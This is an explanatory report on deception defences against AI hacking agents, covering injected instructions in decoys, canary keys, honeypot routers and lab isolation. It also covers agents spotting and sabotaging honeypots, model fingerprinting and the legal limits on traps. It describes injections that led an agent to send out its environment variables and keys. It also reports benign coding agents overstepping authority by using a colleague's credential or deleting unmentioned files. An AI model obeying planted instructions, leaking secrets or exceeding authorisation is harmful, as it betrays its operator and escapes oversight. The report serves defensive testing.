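The researchers tried 14 prompt injections ten times each. Many presented a command as evidence of a vulnerability and encoded it to get the agent to decode it. Of 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded, after about 20 seconds on average. One injection led the agent to send its environment variables, where programs often store API keys, to the server. In their worked example of a full takeover, the researchers intercepted the final command before it ran. This is a useful way to test a counterstrike without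 carrying it out, as long as the team reports the result as an attempted takeover.

The developers then added protections to CAI. It can now run its commands in a disposable container, mark web content as data, block suspicious files and commands, and run a second AI check for injections. With the protections on, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the average delay was 12.3 milliseconds.

That perfect score applies to attacks the developers already knew. Some of the filters match phrases and command patterns from those 14 injections. AgentTrap's request for a key contained no command and looked like part of the exploit, so such filters would probably have missed it. Wang and colleagues don't report which of CAI's optional protections were on, so their result doesn't show that the whole set failed. Running the agent in a disposable container with no key in it would have kept the key safe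 even if every filter had missed the request.

### Isolating the red team's machine

A red team has to assume that its own agent will eventually obey the trap, because the exercise is designed to make that happen. The machine that runs the agent's commands should therefore be disposable, contain no real secrets and have only the network access the exercise requires.

*Disposable* means that each run gets a new environment, started from a clean image. After the run, the team copies the logs to a separate system and deletes the environment. This removes anything the counterstrike installed and keeps leftovers from affecting the next run.

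A container may not be enough for a test that gives the defender control. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that a flaw in the container software or the shared kernel could let an intruder escape to the host. Neither NebuSec nor Baldur demonstrated such an escape from ARTEX, but they weren't testing the host's defences. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own kernel. Running it on a computer that holds nothing else limits the damage if an intruder escapes from the virtual machine too.

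To keep secrets out of the sandbox, the team has to split the harness in two. One part stays outside, holds the API key and communicates with the model. The other runs commands inside the sandbox and returns their output. Heckel used a similar arrangement in 2024, and this kind of split is why Strix couldn't give up its key. Joensen also names Strix as a good example of sandboxing. The split protects the key only if no copy remains in the sandbox's settings, files or command history. The outer part still has to treat everything from the sandbox as untrusted, because a flaw in the harness could let hostile output reach the key.

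When a test like AgentTrap is run in isolation, the agent has no real key to give up, so the team can put a fake one where the agent is likely to look, with a different value for each run. If the fake key turns up in the decoy's log, the counterstrike worked, and the key's value shows which run it came from. The key gives access to nothing, so its capture does no harm.

The network rules should block all traffic except connections to the practice targets and, for a counterstrike, to one receiving server inside the lab. With a split harness, the sandbox doesn't need a route to the model provider, because only the part of the harness outside the sandbox communicates with the provider. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can disconnect the whole lab from the internet.

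These rules also have to keep the agent within its permitted targets, because a written instruction to stay in scope isn't enough. A code review by Café Security Research, cited by The Hacker News, found that ARTEX checks scope only in its own records, not in the commands its agents run. Joensen saw the agent quickly start to consider unrelated companies that resembled the target. He also created a subdomain that pointed back to the visitor's own machine, and ARTEX began to scan itself. An old address record could similarly send an agent to a stranger's server. The lab should therefore run its own address lookup service, list only its own machines there, and use a firewall to block direct connections to any other address.

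## Two trials that ask what a trap adds

Most of the tests so far compared a trap with an undefended system, so they can't show whether fixing the weakness or using an ordinary decoy with no injected text would have protected the system equally well. Two studies from November 2026 come closer to answering this. Both use decoys without injected instructions, so their results are a benchmark that an injection would have to beat.

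### Decoys beside an open leak

*Optional Traps*, by an independent researcher in Jakarta, uses a small web application as a mock records service. Exporting its invented records requires a secret key. The service has one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that shows the key to anyone who requests it.

In the first trial, the researcher left this leak open and put decoys beside it. The decoys included a backup file containing a canary key and an outdated internal interface, which the service listed in two files that attackers often read. In a second version of the trial, the interface also returned endless pages of false leads.

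The attacker, a 9.7-billion-parameter model running on a local computer, never requested a decoy in either version. Both times, it read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute.

The leak gave the agent what it needed before it had any reason to look elsewhere. An agent with a narrow goal and a working way to reach it doesn't have to explore. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested also took the real flag when there was a decoy beside it.

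The trial had only one session per version, so it can't show how often each outcome occurs. In the session without decoys, the agent found the key but kept using it at the wrong address until its three minutes ran out. Taken at face value, the three sessions would suggest that decoys help the attacker.

### Closing the leak, with and without a canary

The researcher then moved the bait to where the leak had been and compared three arms.

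| Arm | Debugging page returns | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| Hardening only | A "not found" error | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Hardening plus canary | A canary key | 0/20 | 19/20 |

When a client uses the canary key, the service blocks that client for 15 minutes, even if it later sends a valid key. In the one session without a block, the agent read the canary key but submitted a different key that the service didn't recognise.

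This trial used a smaller model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Each of the 20 rounds had one session per arm, all with the same task and random seed. The researcher rotated the order of the arms and started every session with a fresh target and new credentials. The researcher set the criteria for a valid result beforehand, including that the agent had to succeed in at least 80% of baseline sessions.

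Compared with hardening alone, the canary added detection and a way to cut off the attacker, but no further protection for the records. Without the hardening-only arm, the canary would have seemed responsible for the fall in exports from 20 out of 20 to none. The tests of Mantis and CHeaT had no such arm.

The tie was almost certain from the start, though, because the service had a single planted weakness and both defended arms removed it. Hardening alone cut exports to zero, so the canary had nothing left to prevent. The trial therefore doesn't show that canaries can't stop attacks. On a system with a second weakness that the defender hasn't found, blocking the attacker early might prevent the rest of the attack.

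A separate check on Google Cloud showed how a trap can stop an attacker that has a valid key. The researcher gave a scripted attacker such a key, so that only detection could stop it. The script logged in to a decoy built with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program. The service refused the script's next export request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was one run with no AI attacker, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often an AI agent would trigger it.

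### What very small models leave open

Models of 4 and 9.7 billion parameters are far weaker than the attackers in most other recent tests. The researcher gave the 4-billion-parameter model the addresses for finding the key and exporting the records, so the trial covers only the use of a known weakness. A stronger agent might find a way in that the researcher hadn't planned. It might also distrust a key on a debugging page, and then the canary would catch fewer than 19 attackers in 20.

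A result of zero successful attacks can also be misleading when the attacking models are weak. In a later trial with several agents attacking at once, none exported any records, but all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist. In another trial, the agents shared one computer and managed only about five steps each before time ran out. Testers can tell a prevented attack from an incompetent one only if the log records each use of the canary, each block and each refused request.

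### Sending a confirmed attacker to a copy

Hardening works only on weaknesses the defender knows about. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, from Soongsil University in South Korea, tests a defence for the others. It works in four steps:

1. Before any attack, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second Opus agent uses the list to design decoy pages, fake endpoints and fake credentials.
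2. A router passes every visitor's requests to the real application. It marks a visitor as suspect after a request with a typical attack pattern or a burst of "not found" errors.
3. The router confirms the visitor as an attacker if it opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or sends an attack pattern to one of the predicted places.
4. From then on, the router sends all of that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which has its own storage and its own fake secret.

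The router is ordinary code, so this static plan needs no language model during the attack. Planning typically cost a little over $2 per application. The researchers also tested an augmented version, with stricter routing rules and a model that adds decoys to the copy during the attack. They found no significant difference between the two versions, so the figures below are for the static plan.

The main targets were the 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from real web applications with publicly known flaws. The attacker received only an address and a list of eight kinds of damage that would count, such as reading a secret file. The researchers also built 20 new tasks that they had not used to design the defence. A grading program inside each application checked whether any of the damage had occurred. In the tests with ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers also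 graded the copy.

| Attacker and tasks | Valid runs (no defence, static plan) | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, static plan | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 40, 40 | 26/40 | 5/40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 38, 31 | 20/40 | 0/40 | 14/40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 20, 20 | 15/20 | 0/20 | 12/20 |

The 0/40 result is weaker than it looks, because nine of the 40 tasks had no valid run with the static plan. On the 30 tasks with valid runs in both arms, ARTEX compromised 15 real targets without the defence and none with it, which is still a large effect. The Opus result is weaker evidence about other attackers, because the researchers designed the decoys using what they had seen Opus do on these same tasks.

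### Why the exploits moved

Grading both copies showed that ARTEX could often still develop a working exploit with the decoys present. Among the tasks it had solved without a defence, it broke into the copy in 10 of the 15 with a valid run on CVE-Bench, and in 12 of 15 on the new tasks. If compromises had dropped because the decoys confused the agent too much to develop an exploit, break-ins would have become rare on the copy too.

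The defence leaves the flaw in the original application and reproduces it in the copy. An exploit that the agent develops after the switch therefore works as it would have on the real application, but reaches only fake data. One run per task is too few to tell whether exploits succeeded exactly as often as they would have without deception.

The distinction matters because the attacker may leave with a working exploit while the real application is still vulnerable. The experiment treated everything arriving through one entrance as the same visitor. A deployed router would have to recognise attackers by session or address, so it would treat an attacker who returned from a new address as an unknown visitor.

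The router also left real targets exposed until it confirmed the attacker, which typically took five or six requests and less than half a minute. The first Opus agent listed the actual flaw in only 22 of 39 plans for CVE-Bench. When the plan missed it, the router depended on ARTEX trying something else first. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload address that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. An agent that went straight to an unlisted flaw might have got through.

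The study has no arm in which the router blocks a confirmed attacker. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the static plan, the confirming signal was an attack pattern sent to a predicted place, which a conventional web filter might also catch. In the other 23, the signal came from decoys and fake endpoints. Blocking on the same signals would almost certainly have protected the real targets equally well, since no target was compromised before the attacker was confirmed and the attacker couldn't change its identity.

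The copy can give the attacker false information. Across both versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those runs, its report correctly called another item a decoy. Opus never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Blocking might also prompt an attacker to return under a new identity sooner than a fake success would, but the study didn't test this.

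### Checking containment, cheating and zeros

Before each arm with ARTEX, the researchers ran a four-point check of the lab's isolation:

- The agent can reach its model provider, but only through a proxy that allows no other destination.
- The agent can reach the practice target.
- The agent can't reach any other outside address.
- The lab logs every blocked attempt.

They repeated the check after adding the component that connected the agent's network to the router, because a new connection can open an unintended way out.

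Because the flaws in CVE-Bench are public, an agent could cheat by looking up a solution. The researchers ruled a run invalid if the agent had contacted sites that publish exploits or advisories, used a web search tool, read another run's files, issued commands to the container system or delegated work to an outside agent. A scanner searched the agent's actions for these five behaviours, and the researchers checked its hits against the full logs. They discarded seven static-plan runs on CVE-Bench because the agent had used a web tool. They also discarded a run without the defence in which ARTEX had compromised the target, because the agent had tried to fetch something from an outside site.

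The scanner missed one channel, the database of the single ARTEX installation that all the runs shared, which kept records from earlier tasks. In 147 of 176 runs, the agent received records of other tasks, and in 22 it received records of an earlier attack on the same flaw. Without the tasks affected by same-flaw records, the comparison was still 13 compromises to none on CVE-Bench and 11 to none on the new tasks.

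A score of zero could also come from a broken grader. To rule this out, the researchers started new instances of 20 tasks and submitted both the real target's secret and the copy's. The grader accepted the real secret and rejected the copy's every time.

The reported 95% confidence intervals are exact and include only valid runs. Zero compromises in 31 runs is compatible with a true compromise rate of up to 11.2%, and zero in 20 runs with a rate of up to 16.8%. These limits apply to the tested tasks and attackers, not to websites in general.

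### AgentSnare's fake maintenance server

*AgentSnare* achieved a similar result while keeping the real application reachable throughout. The four models were tested on the same 15 CVE-Bench applications where CHeaT's planted texts had failed. Without a defence, they succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-application pairings; with AgentSnare, they succeeded in none.

AgentSnare places pointers to a fake maintenance server in page headers, comments and other places that testers inspect. A small language model generates the server's files as the agent requests them, and a conventional program stores every detail so that later answers match earlier ones. The researchers also put other decoys behind the same pointers. The models still exploited 19 pairings with Cowrie, the honeypot that Reworr and Volkov modified, and exploited 13 with a honeypot whose replies came from a larger language model.

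A decoy beside an open route can therefore work if the agent keeps coming across it and finds enough there to continue. Cowrie, an ordinary decoy, reduced the number of exploited pairings by ten, while CHeaT's texts, some of them injections, did not reduce it at all. Neither this study nor the Gingerbread study has an arm with hardening alone.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

A decoy is a useful alarm only if legitimate users leave it alone. In one group trial in *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent running on the 4-billion-parameter model had the correct key in its instructions, but it still opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent on the larger model saw the decoy but didn't use it.

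Better models can make the same mistake. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one short and had a language model simulate what happened next. The coding agent had to submit some code, but the service rejected its credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The three models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Some agents never came across the credential, so the rate among those that did is probably higher.

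A canary credential looks the same to an agent as a colleague's real one. At these rates, 1,000 legitimate sessions in this situation would produce 10 to 60 false alarms. Real attacks are much rarer than that in most companies, so most of the canary's alerts could be false.

Field data are consistent with this. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows computers. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks that AI coding agents triggered, counted by affected machine. In one case, Claude Code listed the credentials stored in Windows. These rules detect suspicious behaviour, not contact with decoys, so the figure isn't a false-alarm rate for canaries.

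The wording of a benign agent's task can hide how often the agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting files that nobody mentioned. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. A team that tells its benign agent to use only its own credentials will therefore probably see fewer false alarms in testing than in everyday use, unless the team's everyday prompts include the same rule.

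How often an agent oversteps also depends on its harness. OpenHands, which stops to ask the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7%. A benign agent in an exercise should therefore use the company's own harness and permissions.

Defenders can also choose a stricter trigger. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a canary made from a settings file that points coding agents to a fake tool server. If a company's own agents routinely connect to such servers, Thinkst, which sells canaries, recommends alerting only when an agent calls one of the fake tools. Even this isn't foolproof. In Thinkst's demonstration, company policy had disabled these connections, but a coding assistant wrote its own commands to reach the server. When the user asked it to call a tool, it did,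 and the alert went off.

The Gingerbread researchers simulated ordinary browsing with a program that follows links. The router treated it as normal in 115 of 117 runs and never confirmed it as an attacker. But the program doesn't log in, search or upload files, and it doesn't look for credentials when a task fails. A user wrongly confirmed as an attacker would have stayed on the fake application because the router never sends anyone back, whereas the block in *Optional Traps* ends after 15 minutes.

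### Four arms for testing an injection

A test needs four arms to find out what injected text adds. The target should have two weaknesses. The defender knows about the first and can close it. The second is harder to find and stays open in every arm, so an attack can still succeed.

| Arm | First weakness | Decoy | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Open | No | No |
| Hardening only | Closed | No | No |
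| Plain decoy | Closed | Yes | No |
| Decoy with injection | Closed | Yes | Yes |

Each arm differs from the one above it in one respect. Suppose agents take the flag in 90% of runs with no defence, 60% with hardening only, 40% with a plain decoy and 40% with the injection. Hardening then lowers the rate by 30 percentage points, the decoy lowers it by another 20, and the injection has no further effect. Comparing only the first and last arms would wrongly attribute the whole 50-point drop to the injection.

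*Optional Traps* has the first three arms but no second weakness. The main Mantis experiment has versions of the first and last arms, with the real weakness open in both. None of the tests described so far has all four arms.

The plain decoy should contain neutral text of the same length in place of the injection, to rule out an effect of clutter alone. The team should also respond to alerts in the same way in both decoy arms. If the first use of a canary cuts the agent off, the agent may never read an injection placed after it, so the team should either switch off automatic blocking for this comparison or place the injection where the agent will read it before using the canary. A team testing a router like the one in the Gingerbread study needs a further arm that blocks attackers based on the same signals the router uses.

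Each arm should include a benign agent doing ordinary tasks, including one in which its own credential fails. Comparing its runs with the plain decoy and with the injection added shows whether the added text causes more false alarms or stops legitimate work.

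## Attackers that expect traps or ignore injected instructions

Even a test with all four arms can make a defence look too good if nothing has warned the attack agent about traps. In most experiments so far, the agents were told nothing about the defence, even though the defenders had detailed knowledge of them. CHeaT and Tracebit, for example, used texts that had already worked on the models in their tests. Real attackers can read the same publications and very easily add a warning to the agent's instructions, or they can give it a tool that recognises a particular decoy.

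### Rouxii: the same evidence with and without clues

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measures how much specific knowledge of honeypots helps an attacker. Its agent, also called Rouxii, scans a machine, probes its services and judges whether each one is real or a honeypot. A language model chooses the probes, and ordinary code runs them.

The researchers compared two versions of the agent that differed only in the prompt. Both received the raw results of their probes, and one also received a rule for classifying honeypots and a note wherever a result contained a known sign of one. Three open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ran both versions on eleven combinations of services, twelve times each. The honeypots were Cowrie, Conpot (which imitates industrial controllers) and GasPot (which imitates petrol station tank gauges). The table shows how many the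 agents identified correctly.

| Fake service | Without clues | With clues |
|---|---|---|
| SSH login (Cowrie) | 98/144 | 141/144 |
| Web page (Conpot) | 82/216 | 215/216 |
| Modbus controller (Conpot) | 0/216 | 194/216 |
| S7 controller (Conpot) | 4/216 | 215/216 |
| Tank gauge (GasPot) | 5/216 | 214/216 |
| All | 189/1,008 (19%) | 979/1,008 (97%) |

The agents without clues had nearly the same evidence but didn't know what it meant. The known signs appeared in 853 of the 857 Conpot and GasPot cases these agents classified.

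Most of the rise from 19% to 97% comes from industrial equipment, which general-purpose models have little information about. The agents recognised Cowrie 68% of the time without any help. In one run, the agent detected that Cowrie accepted logins from several made-up users. A team using an unmodified Cowrie server as a decoy therefore can't assume that an agent will fail to recognise it without a warning.

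The 97% measures how well a model applies a description of a known honeypot, not how well it would spot an unfamiliar one. The range also contained no real industrial devices, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have been right every time. The only check for false alarms was a real SSH server, which the agents mistook for a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases with clues and 7 of 142 without. With clues, the agents raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-4o did after being warned about CHeaT's texts. Looking for a sign that code can check, such as a fixed response to a probe, may cause an attacker far fewer false alarms than a general suspicion of text.

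An agent that recognises a honeypot may also attack it. Cordeiro and colleagues gave Rouxii ways to sabotage the honeypots it found. When it had clues, it chose to do so in 655 of 663 cases. One malformed request froze Conpot while its ports still appeared open, and left no entry in Conpot's log. Another attack changed the station name that GasPot showed to later visitors. The referee in an exercise should therefore record network traffic separately rather than rely on the decoy's own log.

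### Skipping hosts that look fake

An attacker can benefit from a detector even if it makes mistakes. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, designed an agent that decides where to spend a limited budget among eight honeypots and twelve real machines. Before connecting, the agent compares details such as banners and packet lengths with those of known honeypots, and drops the most suspicious hosts. It ranks the rest by

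score = *b* × *V* − (1 − *b*) × *P*

where *b* is how genuine the host looks, from 0 to 1, *V* is the severity of its weakness on the same scale, and *P* is a penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. The agent then subtracts an amount for what it has already spent on that host.

Suppose one host has the most severe weakness possible but looks only slightly more real than fake (*b* = 0.55, *V* = 1), giving it a score of 0.35. Another host has a milder weakness but looks more genuine (*b* = 0.8, *V* = 0.6). It scores 0.39, so the agent attacks this second host first. This is a problem for decoys like those of Mantis, which attract agents by looking easier to break into than anything else.

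After breaking in, the agent runs a few harmless commands and checks whether the machine can send data out. That check suited the test network, where the honeypots blocked outgoing connections and the real machines allowed them. On a company network, a well-protected real server might also block outgoing connections, and the agent would abandon it.

Tracebit points to another clue that an agent can check in bulk, a credential that nobody has used for six months.

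### Agents that name a trap and attack it anyway

Recognising a trap helps an agent only if it then acts differently. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) of the security company Horizon3.ai found that language models often don't. The researchers gave 21 models the 174 questions of Honeyquest, a questionnaire that other researchers had used with 47 human red-teamers. Each question shows a snapshot of a system, such as a file listing or a web server log, and the respondent marks the lines worth attacking and the lines that look like traps. The study collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each question.

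The models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. When a model's reasoning mentioned a possible trap, it still attacked 73.4% of the time. Models that recognised traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick recognised a trap in 10% of its reasoning and took the bait 68% of the time.

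These percentages are probably higher than they would be in a real attack. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn with no tools or memory. There was no penalty for marking a line, so a model could mark both the trap and the real weakness. The models also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the people, so they may have marked more lines. In one of the published examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as bait but attacked a third, a trap it had not recognised. If the 73.4% includes such cases, it doesn't measure how often a model knowingly attacks a trap.

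Complete attacks provide some evidence of the same behaviour. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, the researchers told ARTEX in every arm to distrust convenient shortcuts and check them against the application's behaviour. It still sometimes reported planted secrets as genuine. In one run, it tried a leaked administrator password, called it a decoy when it didn't work, then reported a planted key from the same file as real.

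ARTEX became suspicious mainly when it found an inconsistency. For instance, it distrusted one debugging page because the page reported success even when asked to reach a closed port. In seven other runs, it recorded a planted secret but expressed doubt about it.

### What a general warning does to an attacker

A general warning about possible deception can also hinder attackers, as the Tularosa study found with people. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the study's 139 professional red-teamers. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a network of 50 real computers. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans but could not be broken into. The organisers told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

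One measure was the number of intrusion alerts each person triggered by trying EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, on real computers. The table gives the averages.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| Decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

On this measure, the warning mattered only when there were decoys to find, but other measures showed a difference even without decoys. Among people with no decoys on their network, those who were warned reported an average of 4.8 successful exploits, compared with 8.4 among those who weren't warned.

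The evidence that the warning slowed people down is also mixed. Warned participants took 175 minutes on average to aim the attack tool Metasploit at a real computer, compared with 129 minutes for the others, but that gap could be chance (*p* = 0.07). On networks with decoys, warned participants touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21. The researchers think many went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". The researchers made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

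A warning also made AI agents much less successful in Tracebit's June benchmark. hrbrmstr reports a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. This seems to conflict with the questionnaire, where a model's own suspicion made little difference. The results may differ because an agent in a live account has to choose its next action and can abandon a promising route out of caution, whereas the questionnaire lets it mark everything.

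A warning can make a defence look better than it is. If warned agents attack less even when there are no traps, a team that warns agents only in the defended arm will attribute the warning's effect to the traps.

### When the model ignores the injection

Warnings affect any kind of decoy, but planted instructions can also fail because developers train models to ignore them. In Google DeepMind's tests, fixed injections were already no longer a challenge for models, and NebuSec's direct instructions to ARTEX all failed. Pasquini and colleagues now consider prompt injection generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.

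A failed injection can also do harm, because the agent learns from it that the environment is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues warn that this can ruin the whole honeypot. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes a similar effect in code review. When short pieces of code contained exaggerated assurances to AI reviewers that the code was safe, most of the non-frontier models became more likely to detect the problem. A defender who plants a crude injection may therefore make an unsuspecting agent wary and lose the information that a subtler decoy would have collected.

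Developers' tests of prompt-injection resistance are an imperfect guide to how defensive traps will perform. The tests check whether text in a tool's output can turn an assistant against its user, so the injected task usually conflicts with the user's goal. But Heckel's fake exploit and ArtexPot's decoys offer the agent something that seems to serve its goal, so a model could score very well on the developer's test and still run the fake exploit. The score does have some relevance, because the Claude-based agents that refused AgentTrap's request for a key did so even though the request looked like part of the exploit.

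The attacker also chooses the model, so a defender can't count on facing a weak one. Many ARTEX operators, however, choose cheap models over the best-protected ones. A team that tests an injection only on the strongest model may dismiss a trap that would work on many real attackers, but one that tests only on a cheap model will learn little about the most capable models.

### "Say Shibboleth": identifying an agent without an injection

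*Say Shibboleth* aims to identify the attacker's model and harness rather than stop the attack. It doesn't need the model to obey an injection, because the attacker must give the information the defender wants in order to use a fake service. Pasquini and colleagues named it after a biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word reveals where a speaker comes from.

One of their traps is a fake server that uses MCP, a standard protocol for connecting agents to tools. It offers the keys and passwords for a set of electricity substations. To get them, the agent has to go through several steps:

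1. It opens a session by naming the model it runs on. The trap refuses names in the wrong format, and never shows an example that the agent could copy.
2. It requests the keys, and the server asks for several written records to justify the change. Each must have at least 80 characters, and the agent can't submit the same text twice.
3. It waits for a response that the server deliberately holds back. The time at which the connection closes can reveal the harness's default limit for a command.

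Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of runs, but only 49% of all the names they submitted were correct. In one run, Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts under 69 different names. Many of the false names belonged to retired models. The researchers therefore take the first well-formed name that isn't on their list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

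If there is no usable name, the system counts sequences of two to five characters in the agent's records, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and finds the known model whose samples are most similar. Adding a new model takes a few sample attacks and no retraining.

Different harnesses leave different traces. Hermes Agent, for example, removes the middle of a key before the model sees it, while Claude Code leaves keys intact. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened key, the defender can rule out harnesses that leave keys intact.

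Using both names and writing, the system picked the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, it identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers tested the writing-based part on harnesses or types of task that they had left out when building the classifier, so it had to do more than recognise a familiar setup.

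The researchers also told six models to lie about their names. The names then no longer helped to identify the models, but the writing still did. It is easier to put a false name in a prompt than to control a model's style. An attacker who knew about the trap could also have a second model rewrite each record.

These accuracy figures apply only to attackers on the list of candidates. A model that isn't on the list can still give its own name, but if it gives a false one, comparing its writing with the candidates' can only identify the most similar candidate. The trap also works only if the agent completes the steps required to get the keys.

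Knowing which model an attacker uses could make other defences more effective. For example, a service that first asks for a written record could then choose one of Tracebit's refusal strings to suit the model that wrote the record.

### Three levels of attacker

An exercise can test the same defence against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The model, harness, goal and budget should stay the same, so that only the attacker's knowledge and preparation change.

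| Level | What the red team gives the agent | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | The goal, the target and the permitted scope | The effect on an attacker who hasn't considered traps |
| Warned | The same, plus one general sentence saying that there may be traps | Whether the defence still works on a suspicious agent |
| Adapted | A description of this defence, its known signs and any tools for detecting it | Whether the defence still works once attackers have studied it |

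Mantis, AgentTrap and Tracebit's July study tested agents that had not been warned about traps. The Gingerbread attackers had been warned, and the version of Rouxii that was given clues was adapted to three known honeypots. Gingerbread lists tactics that an adapted attacker might try against its defence, but did not test them. For example, the attacker might cross-check secrets, look for differences between the copy and the original, or change its own apparent identity.

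The exact wording of a warning matters. Heckel told agents that scan results might contain a prompt injection, which reveals both the type of trap and its location. Such a warning is much closer to adaptation than a general remark about deception. The team should therefore settle the warning's wording before the exercise and publish it with the results.

For the adapted level, the red team needs the defence's documentation and a practice copy of the defence. The team can adjust its agent for a set time, ideally as long as the blue team spent tuning the traps, but must then leave the agent unchanged during the scored runs. Those runs should use new file names, addresses and secrets, so that the agent can't avoid a trap just by recognising one of them from practice.

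Each level also needs its own arm without the defence. Suppose uninformed agents take the flag in 90% of undefended runs, while warned agents take it in 60% of undefended runs and 40% of defended ones. Comparing the 90% with the 40% would attribute a 50-percentage-point drop to the defence, but 30 of those points come from the warning and only 20 from the defence.

At the warned and adapted levels, the log should also record how often the agent skips a real target because it suspects a trap, since an agent that avoids every decoy but also abandons the real weakness has still failed. For a defence whose code is public, such as Mantis or ArtexPot, the adapted result best predicts how it will perform against an attacker who has prepared for it.

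## Legal and ethical limits

Whether a trap is legal depends mostly on whose computer it affects. The law generally lets defenders plant text in their own systems but not run code on an attacker's machine. Collecting data from an attacker can be legal, depending on how the defender gets it.

The main statutes are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and the UK Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Neither mentions AI agents, and no court appears to have ruled on a defensive prompt injection under either. For most traps, defenders therefore have to judge legality from the statutes' wording.

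### Planting text in one's own system

The first offence in the US act, which govinfo publishes as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, applies to someone who has "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization". Most of the act's other offences also depend on access. These access offences don't apply to a company that stores an odd sentence in its own database, because it accesses only its own computer.

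One CFAA offence covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation, even if they never access it. Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and damage includes any impairment to the availability of a program. A refusal string is information meant to stop a program, so the offence might cover a defender who plants one. The defender could argue with good reason that the string did nothing until an intruder fetched it, that it changed nothing on the intruder's machine, and that the operator can start the agent again.

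The equivalent UK offence, in section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, fits the use of a refusal string more closely. It covers an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" by someone who knows the act is unauthorised and who either intends to impair a program or is reckless about doing so. A temporary impairment is enough. It is an open question whether a defender who edits their own database is acting in relation to the attacker's computer.

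A prosecution over such a string seems unlikely, because the complainant would have to admit to a break-in. The defender's position is much weaker if the text is on a public page, because a stranger's assistant is allowed to read that page and the assistant's owner could complain without admitting to a crime.

A separate US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, allows companies to use defensive measures on their own systems. It excludes measures that give unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harm it. The law therefore supports planting text that stops or delays an agent, but not attacking the attacker's system. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress extended it only briefly that November, so a company should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

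### Collecting data from an attacker

A defender can usually record whatever a visitor sends to the defender's own server. This includes the visitor's address, commands, and the written change records that Pasquini and colleagues use to identify a model. None of this requires access to another computer. Privacy law still applies, because an internet address can be personal data in the UK and a public honeypot records people who connect by mistake. A defender should therefore decide in advance what to keep and for how long.

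A decoy that asks for an API key, like the one Wang and colleagues built, is harder to classify. The defender never connects to the operator's machine; the agent, which the operator chose to run there, reads the key and sends it. Under the CFAA, a court would have to decide whether tricking someone's software into sending a secret counts as "accessing" the computer that held it.

The UK wording is broader. Section 1 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data held in any computer, if they know the access is unauthorised. A prosecutor could argue that the planted request caused the attacker's computer to read out the key.

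Using a captured API key is much riskier than receiving it. A defender who uses the key to get into the attacker's account is accessing the model provider's computers without permission. The key may also belong to another victim, because criminals steal keys to avoid paying for models. It is safer to report the key to the provider, which can cancel it and investigate the account.

Some decoy files, called beacons, contact the defender when someone opens them on another machine. A beacon that only loads an image from the defender's server does much less than one that runs a program to list the machine's contents, but the legal boundary between the two is uncertain.

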